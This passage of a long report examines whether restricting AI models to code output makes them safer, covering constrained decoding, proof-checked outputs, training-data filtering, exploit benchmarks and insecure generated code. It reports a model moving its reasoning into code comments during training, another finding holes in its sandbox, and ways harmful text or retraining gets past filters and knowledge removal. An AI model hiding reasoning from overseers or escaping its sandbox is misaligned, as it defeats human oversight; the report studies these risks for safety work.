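Newer commercial models may not have this problem. Asking for a format in the prompt left the average scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano about the same or slightly higher. But GPT-5.4-nano did badly when a mask enforced anything other than JSON. On math problems in XML, its accuracy fell from 89% to about 30%, because it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 87% with the same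 prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI had trained the newer model for JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats. A developer who restricts a model to an unusual programming language should check for the same failure.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most recent tests, on open models released between 2024 and 2026. Given the same prompt and format, models forced to follow the format and simple facts about the answer, such as its length, did as well as or better than models whose output was unconstrained. Models still tended to do worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned in free text. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% with its reasoning inside JSON, and its results varied widely with the wording of the prompt. It reached 92% when it reasoned freely first and a second model then put the answer into JSON. The smaller Qwen3-8B,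 however, did slightly better with everything inside JSON.

Kurt was therefore largely right about the mask, and Tam and colleagues were right that asking for structure can make a model reason worse. But the open models in these tests have at most 32 billion parameters, and the commercial ones are small, inexpensive versions. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to code generation, where a grammar sets the presentation but can also rule out programs that would never work.

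### When the restriction helps

Programming languages have rules beyond grammar. In TypeScript, a language widely used for web applications, a programmer can declare that a variable holds a number. A later line that tries to convert that variable to capital letters is grammatical, but the compiler rejects it because only text can be converted that way. Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a mask that enforces these type rules. At each step, it blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete a correctly typed program.

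Blocking type errors more than halved compilation errors across a range of models, and consistently increased the share of programs that worked, whether the task was to write, translate or repair code. A type error is nearly always a real mistake, so blocking it can steer the model towards a program that does what the user wants. JSON's brackets and field names, by contrast, have no bearing on the answer to a math problem.

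Writing code can also replace some of the reasoning a model would otherwise do in prose. In program-aided reasoning, such as the Program of Thoughts method that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes a program and an interpreter does the calculation. In one of Tam and colleagues' examples, Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times as much after that. The model can write `40*10 + 5*10*1.2`, and the interpreter calculates her pay as $460. The model still has to understand the question, because the interpreter won't correct a program that applies the higher rate to all 45 hours.

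Banerjee and colleagues' second experiment divided the work in a similar way. The models translated logic puzzles written in English into formulas, and a program called Prover9 worked out what followed from them.

| Model | Reasoning, no mask | Mask throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7% | 28.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 37.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 39.4% | 46.3% |

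In this test, models masked from the first token did at least as well as models that reasoned freely. Unmasked models often wrote formulas that Prover9 couldn't read. With Llama, 57% of the formulas were usable without a mask, compared with 86% with one. The masked models could also still reason in comments, which the grammar allowed.

### Where the reasoning goes

Developers usually let the model reason freely and restrict only its answer. They choose a trigger, and the software switches the mask on when the model produces it. If the trigger is a symbol such as a bracket, it may appear during the reasoning and switch the mask on too soon. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by using the token that would normally end the model's reply. Every answer then had a valid format, and the method added only 5 to 20 tokens. A second call to reformat the answer also works, but it roughly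 doubles the number of tokens.

A text-to-SQL system built this way can show its users only SQL even though the model first wrote several paragraphs of English. If a developer applies the mask from the first token instead, the model can still reason in comments, as the logic experiment showed. Models sometimes start doing this without any mask. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that during reinforcement learning, Cursor's model began to leave long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, in code comments. At other times it ignored all its tools except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour.

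The researchers don't explain why it happened or say how often. Cursor's training penalised long attempts, which might have encouraged the model to move its reasoning from thinking tokens into code comments. But the penalty counted both thinking tokens and tokens in tool calls, which include comments in file edits. Moving the reasoning would have reduced the penalty only if tool-call tokens counted for less, and Cursor hasn't published the weights.

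Composer 2's behaviour shows that a model can start using comments as a scratchpad without anyone intending it to. It isn't evidence that a code-only filter drives reasoning into comments, because Composer 2 was free to write prose. A filter that accepts any valid program would let through this reasoning and anything else written in comments, including harmful text. Blocking comments wouldn't fully prevent this, since variable names and quoted text can also carry text like this.

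A developer who wants code without comments can use the mask to block them while the model is writing, or have software delete them once the program is finished. Blocking them prevents any reasoning the model would have done in the comments. Deleting them afterwards lets the model use them first and doesn't change how the program runs.

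## Does limiting output to code keep harmful content out?

An ordinary filter that limits a model's output to code can't stop it from misleading people or explaining how to make a weapon, because a program can contain any text. Researchers who argue for restricted AI systems have usually meant tighter limits, which block more but also make a system less useful.

### The case for restricted systems

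In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles, AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with a future system far more intelligent than people, whose goals might be flawed. An oracle can do harm only through what people do with its answers, so a developer can reduce the danger by limiting what those answers contain. A "yes" leaves much less room for manipulation than an essay. Even so, Armstrong and his colleagues considered such a system potentially dangerous.

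*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of many separate services with narrow tasks, such as translation or engineering design, with no single system pursuing goals of its own. A translation system takes in a text, returns another text and stops. It may need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but training it for quality and efficiency focuses that knowledge on the text at hand, and long-term plans would only interfere with the task.

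Drexler's argument is about a system's goals and doesn't imply that the output is harmless. A translator with no ambitions will still accurately translate dangerous instructions. Drexler himself lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services.

He also points out that an oracle can be manipulative if its developer rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *q*, and the advice is worth *V* if followed and nothing otherwise. A developer who rewards results trains the system to maximise *q* · *V*. Advice worth 10 that 40% of clients follow then scores 4, while advice worth 6 that 90% follow scores 5.4. The system can also raise its score by making weak advice more persuasive. If the developer rewards only *V*, the better advice scores higher and manipulation does not raise the score. Likewise, a persuasive comment does not increase a coding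 model's reward if the reward depends only on automatic tests, but it may if the reward depends on a reviewer's approval.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want AI to deliver programs together with proofs, building on the proof-carrying code that George Necula introduced in the 1990s. People write a formal specification of what a program must and must not do. An AI then writes the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a false proof whatever the AI's goals are. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the finished programs won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They would also build the check into hardware, so that a drone or a DNA synthesis machine can't operate without a valid proof.

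A proof that a drone is safe has to cover more than its software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore add a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then shows that the system meets its safety specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, and point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

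### Text that passes as code

A filter that accepts any valid program is much weaker than any of these proposals, because comments, names and strings (pieces of quoted text, such as error messages) can hold almost any words. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task in CursorBench involves changing 181 lines. At 40 characters a line and about six characters a word, including the space, those lines have room for about 1,200 words. A typical fix in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, changes only seven to ten lines, but those could still hold 50 to 70 words.

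Harmful text can also appear openly in code. A program that prints a leaflet is an ordinary program, and a model can write one for a harmful leaflet as easily as for a harmless one. A developer can't rely on the model's safety training to prevent this, because training a model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary text transfers imperfectly to code.

### Tighter limits and their costs

A developer can tighten the filter step by step. The table shows how well each rule blocks three kinds of harm, assuming the software enforces it without mistakes.

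| What the system may output | Persuasion | Biological or chemical advice | Harmful programs | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid program | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Explanations outside the code |
| Programs without comments or free strings | Mostly blocked | Harder to convey | Not blocked | Documentation, new messages, most web pages |
| Read-only queries in a small language | Blocked | Blocked, unless the database contains it | Blocked | All general programming |
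| The verdict on a machine-checked proof | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Everything except questions with a formal statement |

Comments are easy to delete, but programs need strings for file names, web addresses and messages. A developer could allow only strings that already appear in the user's project. That would stop the model from writing an essay, but also from writing a new error message or the text of a web page. Variable and function names can still carry words. Software could replace them with meaningless labels, but that would make the program hard to read. A program can also, when it runs, produce text that doesn't appear in its source.

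Restricting comments does not stop a model from writing harmful programs, the most obvious danger of a coding model, because those programs work just as well without comments. It does restrict the explanations that make code easier to review.

A small query language is a much tighter limit. Suppose a library lets a model search its catalogue by author, title and year, using only values from the user's question. The model can't persuade anyone, because everything the user reads comes from the catalogue. The risk depends on what the database contains and who has permission to see it. Full SQL would be much looser, since it has comments, strings and commands that change or delete data. A developer has to leave those out of the grammar or make the database refuse them. The resulting system can look things up in one database, but it can't build software.

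Bits give a rough measure of how much a model can convey under each rule. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per character, so the 7,240 characters in the median CursorBench change could hold about 7,000 bits. A choice among 1,000 permitted queries conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one. Repeated use can convey more, and the number of bits doesn't measure harm. A misleading answer about which of two policies is safer takes only one bit and could cause a disaster.

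A proof checker reduces that risk because it rejects false answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, whose kernel, a small program, checks every step before accepting a proof. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that the result is certain as long as the kernel is sound, whereas a chatbot's proof in ordinary language has no such guarantee.

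A Lean file can also contain comments and invented names, so a reader of the proof could still come across unwanted text. In the strictest arrangement, the software checks the proof, deletes it and reports only whether it passed. Mathematicians would then lose the proof's ideas, which are often what they value, though the loss may be smaller for proofs that few people would read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, runs to roughly half a million lines. When an attempt fails, the user also can't tell whether the statement is false, was too hard for the model to prove, or is true with a proof that the model withheld.

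The greater drawback is that someone has to state the theorem in advance, and in much research, finding the right statement is the hard part. A developer could let the model suggest theorems too, which would make it more useful but also give it a way to influence what people work on.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. A programmer who wants a sorting program *f* might ask for a proof that, for every list *x*, the output *f*(*x*) is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. If the program has access to the internet, the specification must also forbid sending a copy of the list elsewhere.

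Tegmark and Omohundro suggest computer security as an early use, and consider it easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a login program that keeps everyone out also meets that specification, and so does one that lets in a thief with a stolen password. Both errors are in the specification, so a better prover won't catch them. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the gap between what people specify and what they intend as one of the central problems of AI safety.

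The same gap exists in mathematics. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof worked on them. If a translator changes the meaning of a problem, Lean's kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. AI systems increasingly do this translation themselves, which saves work, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

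Some critics doubt that proofs can cover the outside world at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a safety proof for a general AI based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is a serious objection to a proof that an AI will never harm anyone, but it matters much less for a proof about a single program, where the assumptions mostly concern the programming language and the computer. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people have built and verified seL4, the core of an operating system, though with what they call "gargantuan effort".

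Many requests also have no formally correct answer because they depend on human judgement. One approach is to have two AI models debate in front of a person, but this assumes that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead proposes methods for checking a single model's work, including work that draws on human judgement or information from the web. This could extend checking beyond mathematics, but mistaken human judgements would still be a problem.

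### Removing knowledge

An output filter leaves the model's knowledge intact, so it protects people only while the developer runs both the model and the filter on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data gives protection that stays with the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but remain as capable as usual in other areas.

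Their filter had two stages. It first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the data. A small language model then classified the remaining documents as being about either the unwanted subject or ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

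The study tested the models on a public benchmark of harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The study therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a version that scored each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version with separate scoring.

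The table compares how well filtering and circuit breaking kept the models from answering the biology questions. Circuit breaking is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Situation | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Effective | Effective |
| After further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text | Effective | Soon fails |
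| After further training on 305 million tokens of related biology text | Largely effective | Fails much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Ineffective | Effective |
| Further training and answer supplied | Ineffective | Ineffective |

Filtering withstood further training better than circuit breaking because the model had never learned the material. Circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that the model still has, and even harmless training can bring it back. But a filtered model can still read and reason, so it can use the missing facts if someone supplies them. Combining the two methods gave the best overall protection, but it still failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the answer.

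O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. This didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

The evidence for resistance to retraining has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. That is more than earlier researchers had tried, but a small budget for a well-funded group. The models were also small and hadn't been trained as chatbots or agents. Finally, a model's ability to answer factual questions only roughly indicates whether it could help someone do harm.

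Access to a search tool can also weaken the protection. Composer 2 can search the web, and a filtered model with the same tool could look up what it hadn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model may add little. A company that hosts its own model could benefit from the model's ability to look things up, by keeping sensitive information in a separate database and opening it only to users it trusts.

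### What would a code-trained model know?

Training a model only on code also limits its knowledge, but it selects data by file type rather than by subject. It excludes almost all ordinary books and web pages, including most writing about biology and chemistry, though it may keep scientific software and the manuals stored with it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far less data but targeted a particular danger. A developer who wants a code-trained model to lack biological knowledge would therefore need to filter the code by subject too.

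O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that if the resulting model had no such knowledge, brief retraining wouldn't easily supply it. However, they didn't test a code-trained model, and their models had learned plenty of general science that a code-trained model might lack. The same approach would be much harder to apply to computer security, because knowing how to program includes knowing how software fails.

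Developers of early coding models checked their models for harmful output. Meta tested Code Llama for toxic, biased and untruthful text in 2023, and the StarCoder2 developers tested for toxicity and bias. These tests covered prose, which makes sense because the models had learned from a lot of it.

Coding specialists, by contrast, start with a general model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities and rarely removes them. A little further training can bring a hidden ability back. Composer 2's much heavier training may have erased more, but poor answers about biology wouldn't be enough to show that.

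### From tools to agents

Commercial pressure may also lead companies to loosen restrictions. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. People take time to read advice and carry it out, so a company that lets its system act can work faster. He also argued that acting makes a system more capable, because it can choose which information to gather and learn from the results of its own actions.

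The history of coding models fits this argument well. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how early products completed a programmer's code, later ones answered requests as assistants, and recent ones work through whole codebases as agents. The median task in Cursor's benchmark also more than doubled in size between the first and third versions, and developers increasingly ask agents to run long commands, monitor experiments and analyse data. Cursor sells agents, so it has an interest in presenting them as what developers want, but Cognition and OpenAI have also moved towards agents.

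Gwern's point about capability also applies here. In the CursorBench task with the failed scoring job, the agent had to search the logs to find the cause, which a completion tool couldn't have done. An agent can also run a program, see that it fails and try again.

The pressure is stronger in some settings than in others. Code completion remains useful where programmers want an instant suggestion, and a company may prefer a read-only query system to protect its data. Drexler expected competition to push people to hand over quick, tactical decisions, but saw much less reason for them to give up strategic ones, where speed matters less and people can weigh the advice. Coding agents have mostly followed that pattern so far. People still choose what to build, although the short requests typical of CursorBench leave many design decisions to the agent.

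A code-only filter is even less useful as a safety measure for agents. An agent acts by writing commands, and a command to delete files or upload data is valid code. The filter would let that command through but block a prose explanation of what the agent was about to do.

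## How useful is a coding specialist to an attacker?

Restricting a model to code reduces the risk of cyber misuse less than it reduces any other risk, because breaking into software is a programming skill. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to find it, work out which inputs trigger it, and understand what the program then does wrong. An attacker needs the same knowledge, so training a model to fix flaws also teaches it much of what an attacker would want.

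Defenders need some of the same skills as attackers, including the ability to write exploits. An exploit is a working attack that turns a flaw into real harm, such as running unauthorised code on someone else's computer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that exploits help security teams judge how serious a flaw is, decide what to fix first and check that a defence holds. A model that can write exploits also lets people with less expertise carry out attacks.

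Patching flaws and exploiting them are overlapping but different skills. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) scored the same AI agents on both. OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 90% on patching and 32.5% on exploiting, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 87.5% and 57.5%. The custom agents were more balanced, scoring 45% to 60% on patching and 40% to 67.5% on exploiting. A product built for programmers can therefore be better at defence than at attack, although newer models have become much better at both.

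### What counts as a successful exploit

Cognition reports results on two exploit benchmarks for SWE-2.1, which it built on Kimi K3 rather than Kimi K3.1.

| Measure | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 36.1% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 91% |
| ExploitGym, success | 12.1% | 27.3% | 20.7% | 34.5% |
| ExploitGym, flag captured | 18.1% | 44.8% | 29.3% | Not reported |

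*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The agent receives the vulnerable version and the developers' fix for each flaw. The benchmark divides the work into 16 steps in five tiers. At the bottom, the agent only has to run the faulty code. Higher up, it has to trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the engine and get past the barrier that contains such faults. At the top, it has to run code of its own choosing. Software checks each step, and the engine's usual defences stay on.

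This scoring gives credit for partial progress. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the public leaderboard shows the average number of steps a model reached. If Cognition's percentages are also such averages, a model that reached 12 of the 16 steps on every flaw would score 75% without taking full control. SWE-2.1's 80% therefore doesn't mean it took over the engine in four cases out of five.

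The higher steps separated the models much more clearly in Lee and Brumley's tests of May 2026. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code in nearly every case, but none of them ran its own code in the standard set-up. GPT-5.5 did so once, in OpenAI's own harness. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic had not released to the public, succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws. By November, Cognition was listing a score of 100% for the general model GPT-6.2 Sol, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement among the strongest models.

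ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to retrieve a secret string. An attempt succeeds only if the agent retrieves the string and a second AI agent, after reading the record of the attempt, judges that the attack used the intended flaw.

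SWE-2.1 captured the flag in 44.8% of cases but succeeded in only 27.3%, because about two fifths of its captures failed the second check. The stricter figure better measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the capture rate is closer to the practical danger.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the agents two hours and turned off standard defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120, or 13%. Turning the defences on substantially reduced success but didn't eliminate it. SWE-2.1's 27.3% is higher than both results, but Cognition plots its own runs for up to six hours, so the time limits may have differed.

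Cognition also found that each doubling of SWE-2.1's running time added about the same number of percentage points to its capture rate. Low cost, the main commercial advantage of coding specialists, therefore helps attackers too, because they can afford longer runs and more attempts with a cheap model.

Still, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the specialist on both benchmarks in Cognition's results, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded on 47.9% of ExploitGym. Cognition, which reported these figures, sells security services that use its models.

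### Spillover or deliberate training?

If models become good at attacking only because developers train them on security tasks, a developer could prevent this by leaving those tasks out. But if the skill comes from general coding ability, every strong coding model carries the risk, whatever its developer intended.

SWE-2.1, whose training included cybersecurity tasks, more than doubled SWE-2's scores on both exploit benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence that coding training alone improves exploit skills. Cognition also included cybersecurity tasks in the training of SWE-2 Flash, which scored 34.8% on ExploitBench, compared with 11.3% for its base model. Cognition says it "targeted cybersecurity work" to help defenders. The same limitation applies to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding specialist of February 2026, which OpenAI trained to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief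 Asia.

Mythos Preview is better evidence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's cyber abilities to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. If so, general improvements produced a very large gain in attacking ability. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released to the public, never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench.

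This is a company's explanation of its own model, though, not the result of a controlled experiment. Coding and reasoning improved together in Mythos Preview, so nobody can tell from it how much the coding contributed. Mythos Preview is also a general model, and a specialist with the same coding skill but weaker reasoning might gain less.

However, *CyberGym* (2025), an older test of whether agents could reproduce known flaws, found that models specialised in software engineering succeeded at most 2.0% of the time. GPT-5, a general model, succeeded 7.7% of the time, rising to 22.0% when it was allowed to reason at length. Coding practice alone had evidently not taught those early specialists much about security. They were far weaker than SWE-2, so coding skill may carry over to security only once a model can reason through a long task.

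A more convincing test would be to train one base model on coding tasks, with all security work removed, and compare its exploit scores before and after. Until someone publishes such a test, it would be unwise to assume that leaving out security tasks keeps a strong coding model safe.

### Why OpenAI treated a coding model as "High"

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

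OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it that way as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'".

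GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It improved most in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. It barely improved on the other two tests, matching GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level security puzzles and scoring 90%, compared with 87%, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

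OpenAI says that passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The simulated networks, for example, had no active defenders who might have noticed an attack and stopped it. Irregular, an outside security company, found in its *Model Evaluation* that the model was strong on well-defined tasks but weak at planning over long periods and adapting to new situations. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

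OpenAI acted on the label even though the evidence was uncertain. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions while still helping with work that could serve attackers or defenders. Automated monitors check prompts, tool use and outputs, and OpenAI can restrict accounts with a record of risky use. People who often use the most sensitive functions must verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also routes suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a general model it considers less capable at cybersecurity.

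### Who gets access

Cognition monitored the training of SWE-2.1, during which the model found holes in its sandbox. It released the model with safeguards against a narrow set of very harmful activities, and says it adjusted them to leave most defensive work unaffected. Some advanced defensive work needs abilities that the safeguards restrict, so Cognition is offering a more permissive version, SWE-2.1 Cyber, through its Devin Security product.

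Cognition was more cautious with SWE-2 Flash. The company wants customers and researchers to be able to inspect the model and run it on their own machines, which requires giving them the weights. But attackers could also use the model's abilities, so Cognition is not publishing the weights for now and plans to share them securely with trusted companies and research laboratories.

Withholding one model may not deny attackers much. SWE-2 Flash scored 34.8% on ExploitBench, close to the 31.1% scored by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose Chinese developer has usually published its models' weights. Withholding SWE-2 Flash matters more if its weights would give attackers a better starting point for further training, but a single score can't show whether they would.

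The case for giving defenders access is that if attackers will get capable models anyway, restricting everyone equally leaves defenders worse off. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, before models of that strength became common. Anthropic says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its access programme for security professionals to three tiers.

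After a defender finds a flaw, people remain exposed until someone fixes it and users install the update. Cognition's *Security Vulnerability Remediation Program* says that security teams already have more findings than engineers can safely fix. The document is marketing for a repair service, but it identifies a real weakness in the argument for access. Better detection helps defenders most when they can also repair flaws faster, and the high patching scores in BountyBench suggest that coding agents could help them do so.

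The head start may also be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. This makes early access for defenders more urgent and limits how long restrictions on any one model can help.

GPT-5.5 launched with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could use the model without them. Epoch AI describes some people's argument that the danger is exaggerated because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But the two models were far apart on ExploitBench, and Wang and colleagues needed a special access programme to test GPT-5.5 with its safeguards disabled.

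### Does an attacker need a general model?

The evidence shows no clear advantage for either kind of model in the technical parts of an attack. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Irregular compared GPT-5.3-Codex with two earlier models.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex (specialist) | GPT-5.2-Codex (specialist) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
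| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The general model did at least as well as both specialists in every category, though Irregular ran it in a different harness from GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have helped it. But in OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.2 Thinking completed 47% of the scenarios, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The harness can matter more than the specialisation. The security company Cogent reported that its specialist model, VR-1, scored about twice as high as three general models running in their default harnesses. SiliconANGLE reported that the general models came within a few percentage points of VR-1 when they ran in Cogent's harness. All of them then had success rates near or below 30%.

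Other parts of an attack depend on language. An attacker may pose as a colleague, send messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, or keep up a false identity for weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that its security puzzles don't measure these skills, so a model could score high on the puzzles and still lack much of what a real campaign may need.

A specialist built on a general base probably keeps most of the base model's non-coding skills. SWE-2.1 started from a model designed for knowledge work as well as coding, and GPT-5.3-Codex matched the general GPT-5.2 on professional tasks. OpenAI also found that the two behaved similarly in conversational safety tests, but those tests measure whether a model produces forbidden content, not how well it can deceive someone.

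A code-trained model might be worse at deception, since most of the English in its training data is technical. This would protect people only from an attacker who had no other model. Anyone else could use a general-purpose model to write deceptive messages and the coding model for the technical work.

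## What can go wrong when no one is misusing the model?

A coding model can cause harm even when all its users mean well. It may write a program that works but lets strangers read private data, or recommend a software package that doesn't exist. Training can also teach it behaviour its developer didn't want. Restricting a model to code doesn't remove these problems, because they all arise from code.

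### Programs that work but aren't secure

Insecure code is easy to miss because it usually works. Suppose a program reads in the number of items on a shopping list and sets aside memory for that many without checking the number. It works for anyone with an ordinary list, but someone who enters an enormous number could use up the computer's memory. Entering −1 could do the same, because the program stores the number in a form that can't be negative, so −1 becomes a huge positive number.

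*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool then based on OpenAI's Codex. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce a well-known security weakness, and collected up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose situations that invite mistakes, so the rate in everyday programming may have been lower.

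Codex was trained on a large amount of public code that nobody had checked for flaws. As Pearce and colleagues point out, such a model produces the most likely completion rather than the best one. When the training data contains a programmer's mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting that mistake. Training on more code of the same quality therefore won't necessarily make the model's own code safer.

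Later researchers attacked the finished programs instead of only inspecting them. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle requests from strangers. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. They tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood attacks written by security experts. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, 60%. The smaller o3-mini wrote the most programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, 35%. The true share of secure programs may be lower, since a program that survives these attacks could still have other flaws.

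One task was to write a calculator that takes a sum from the user as text. The easiest solution is to pass the text to the programming language's evaluation function, which returns 5 for "2+3". But the function will also run any code the user types, so a stranger could take control of the server. A secure version has to check the text first, and for this task the secure solutions were 15.1% longer than the insecure ones. Across all tasks, the average difference was 5.9%.

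Coding agents also write working but insecure code in larger projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of real open-source projects. A human programmer had once written each feature insecurely, and someone had later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran separate tests for function and security. With Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, 57.0% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were also secure, so 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure.

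In Django, a framework for building websites, the agent had to write a function that checks passwords. Its version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version runs a dummy check so that every reply takes about the same time. An attacker can time the agent's version to work out which usernames exist. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this, because both versions give the right answer.

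Warning the agent about security weaknesses helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told it which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of its solutions were secure but only 50.0% worked. It listed about seven types of weakness per task and still often missed the relevant one. Vero and colleagues got better results from a general reminder about security, but only with models that reason at length before answering.

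These benchmarks don't show that people write safer code than models. The researchers chose each SusVibes task because human programmers had failed it at least once. But *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites studies that found more security problems in code from language models than in human code. In one, models writing in C often left out defensive checks, such as making sure that data fits in the memory set aside for it.

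### Are specialists more secure?

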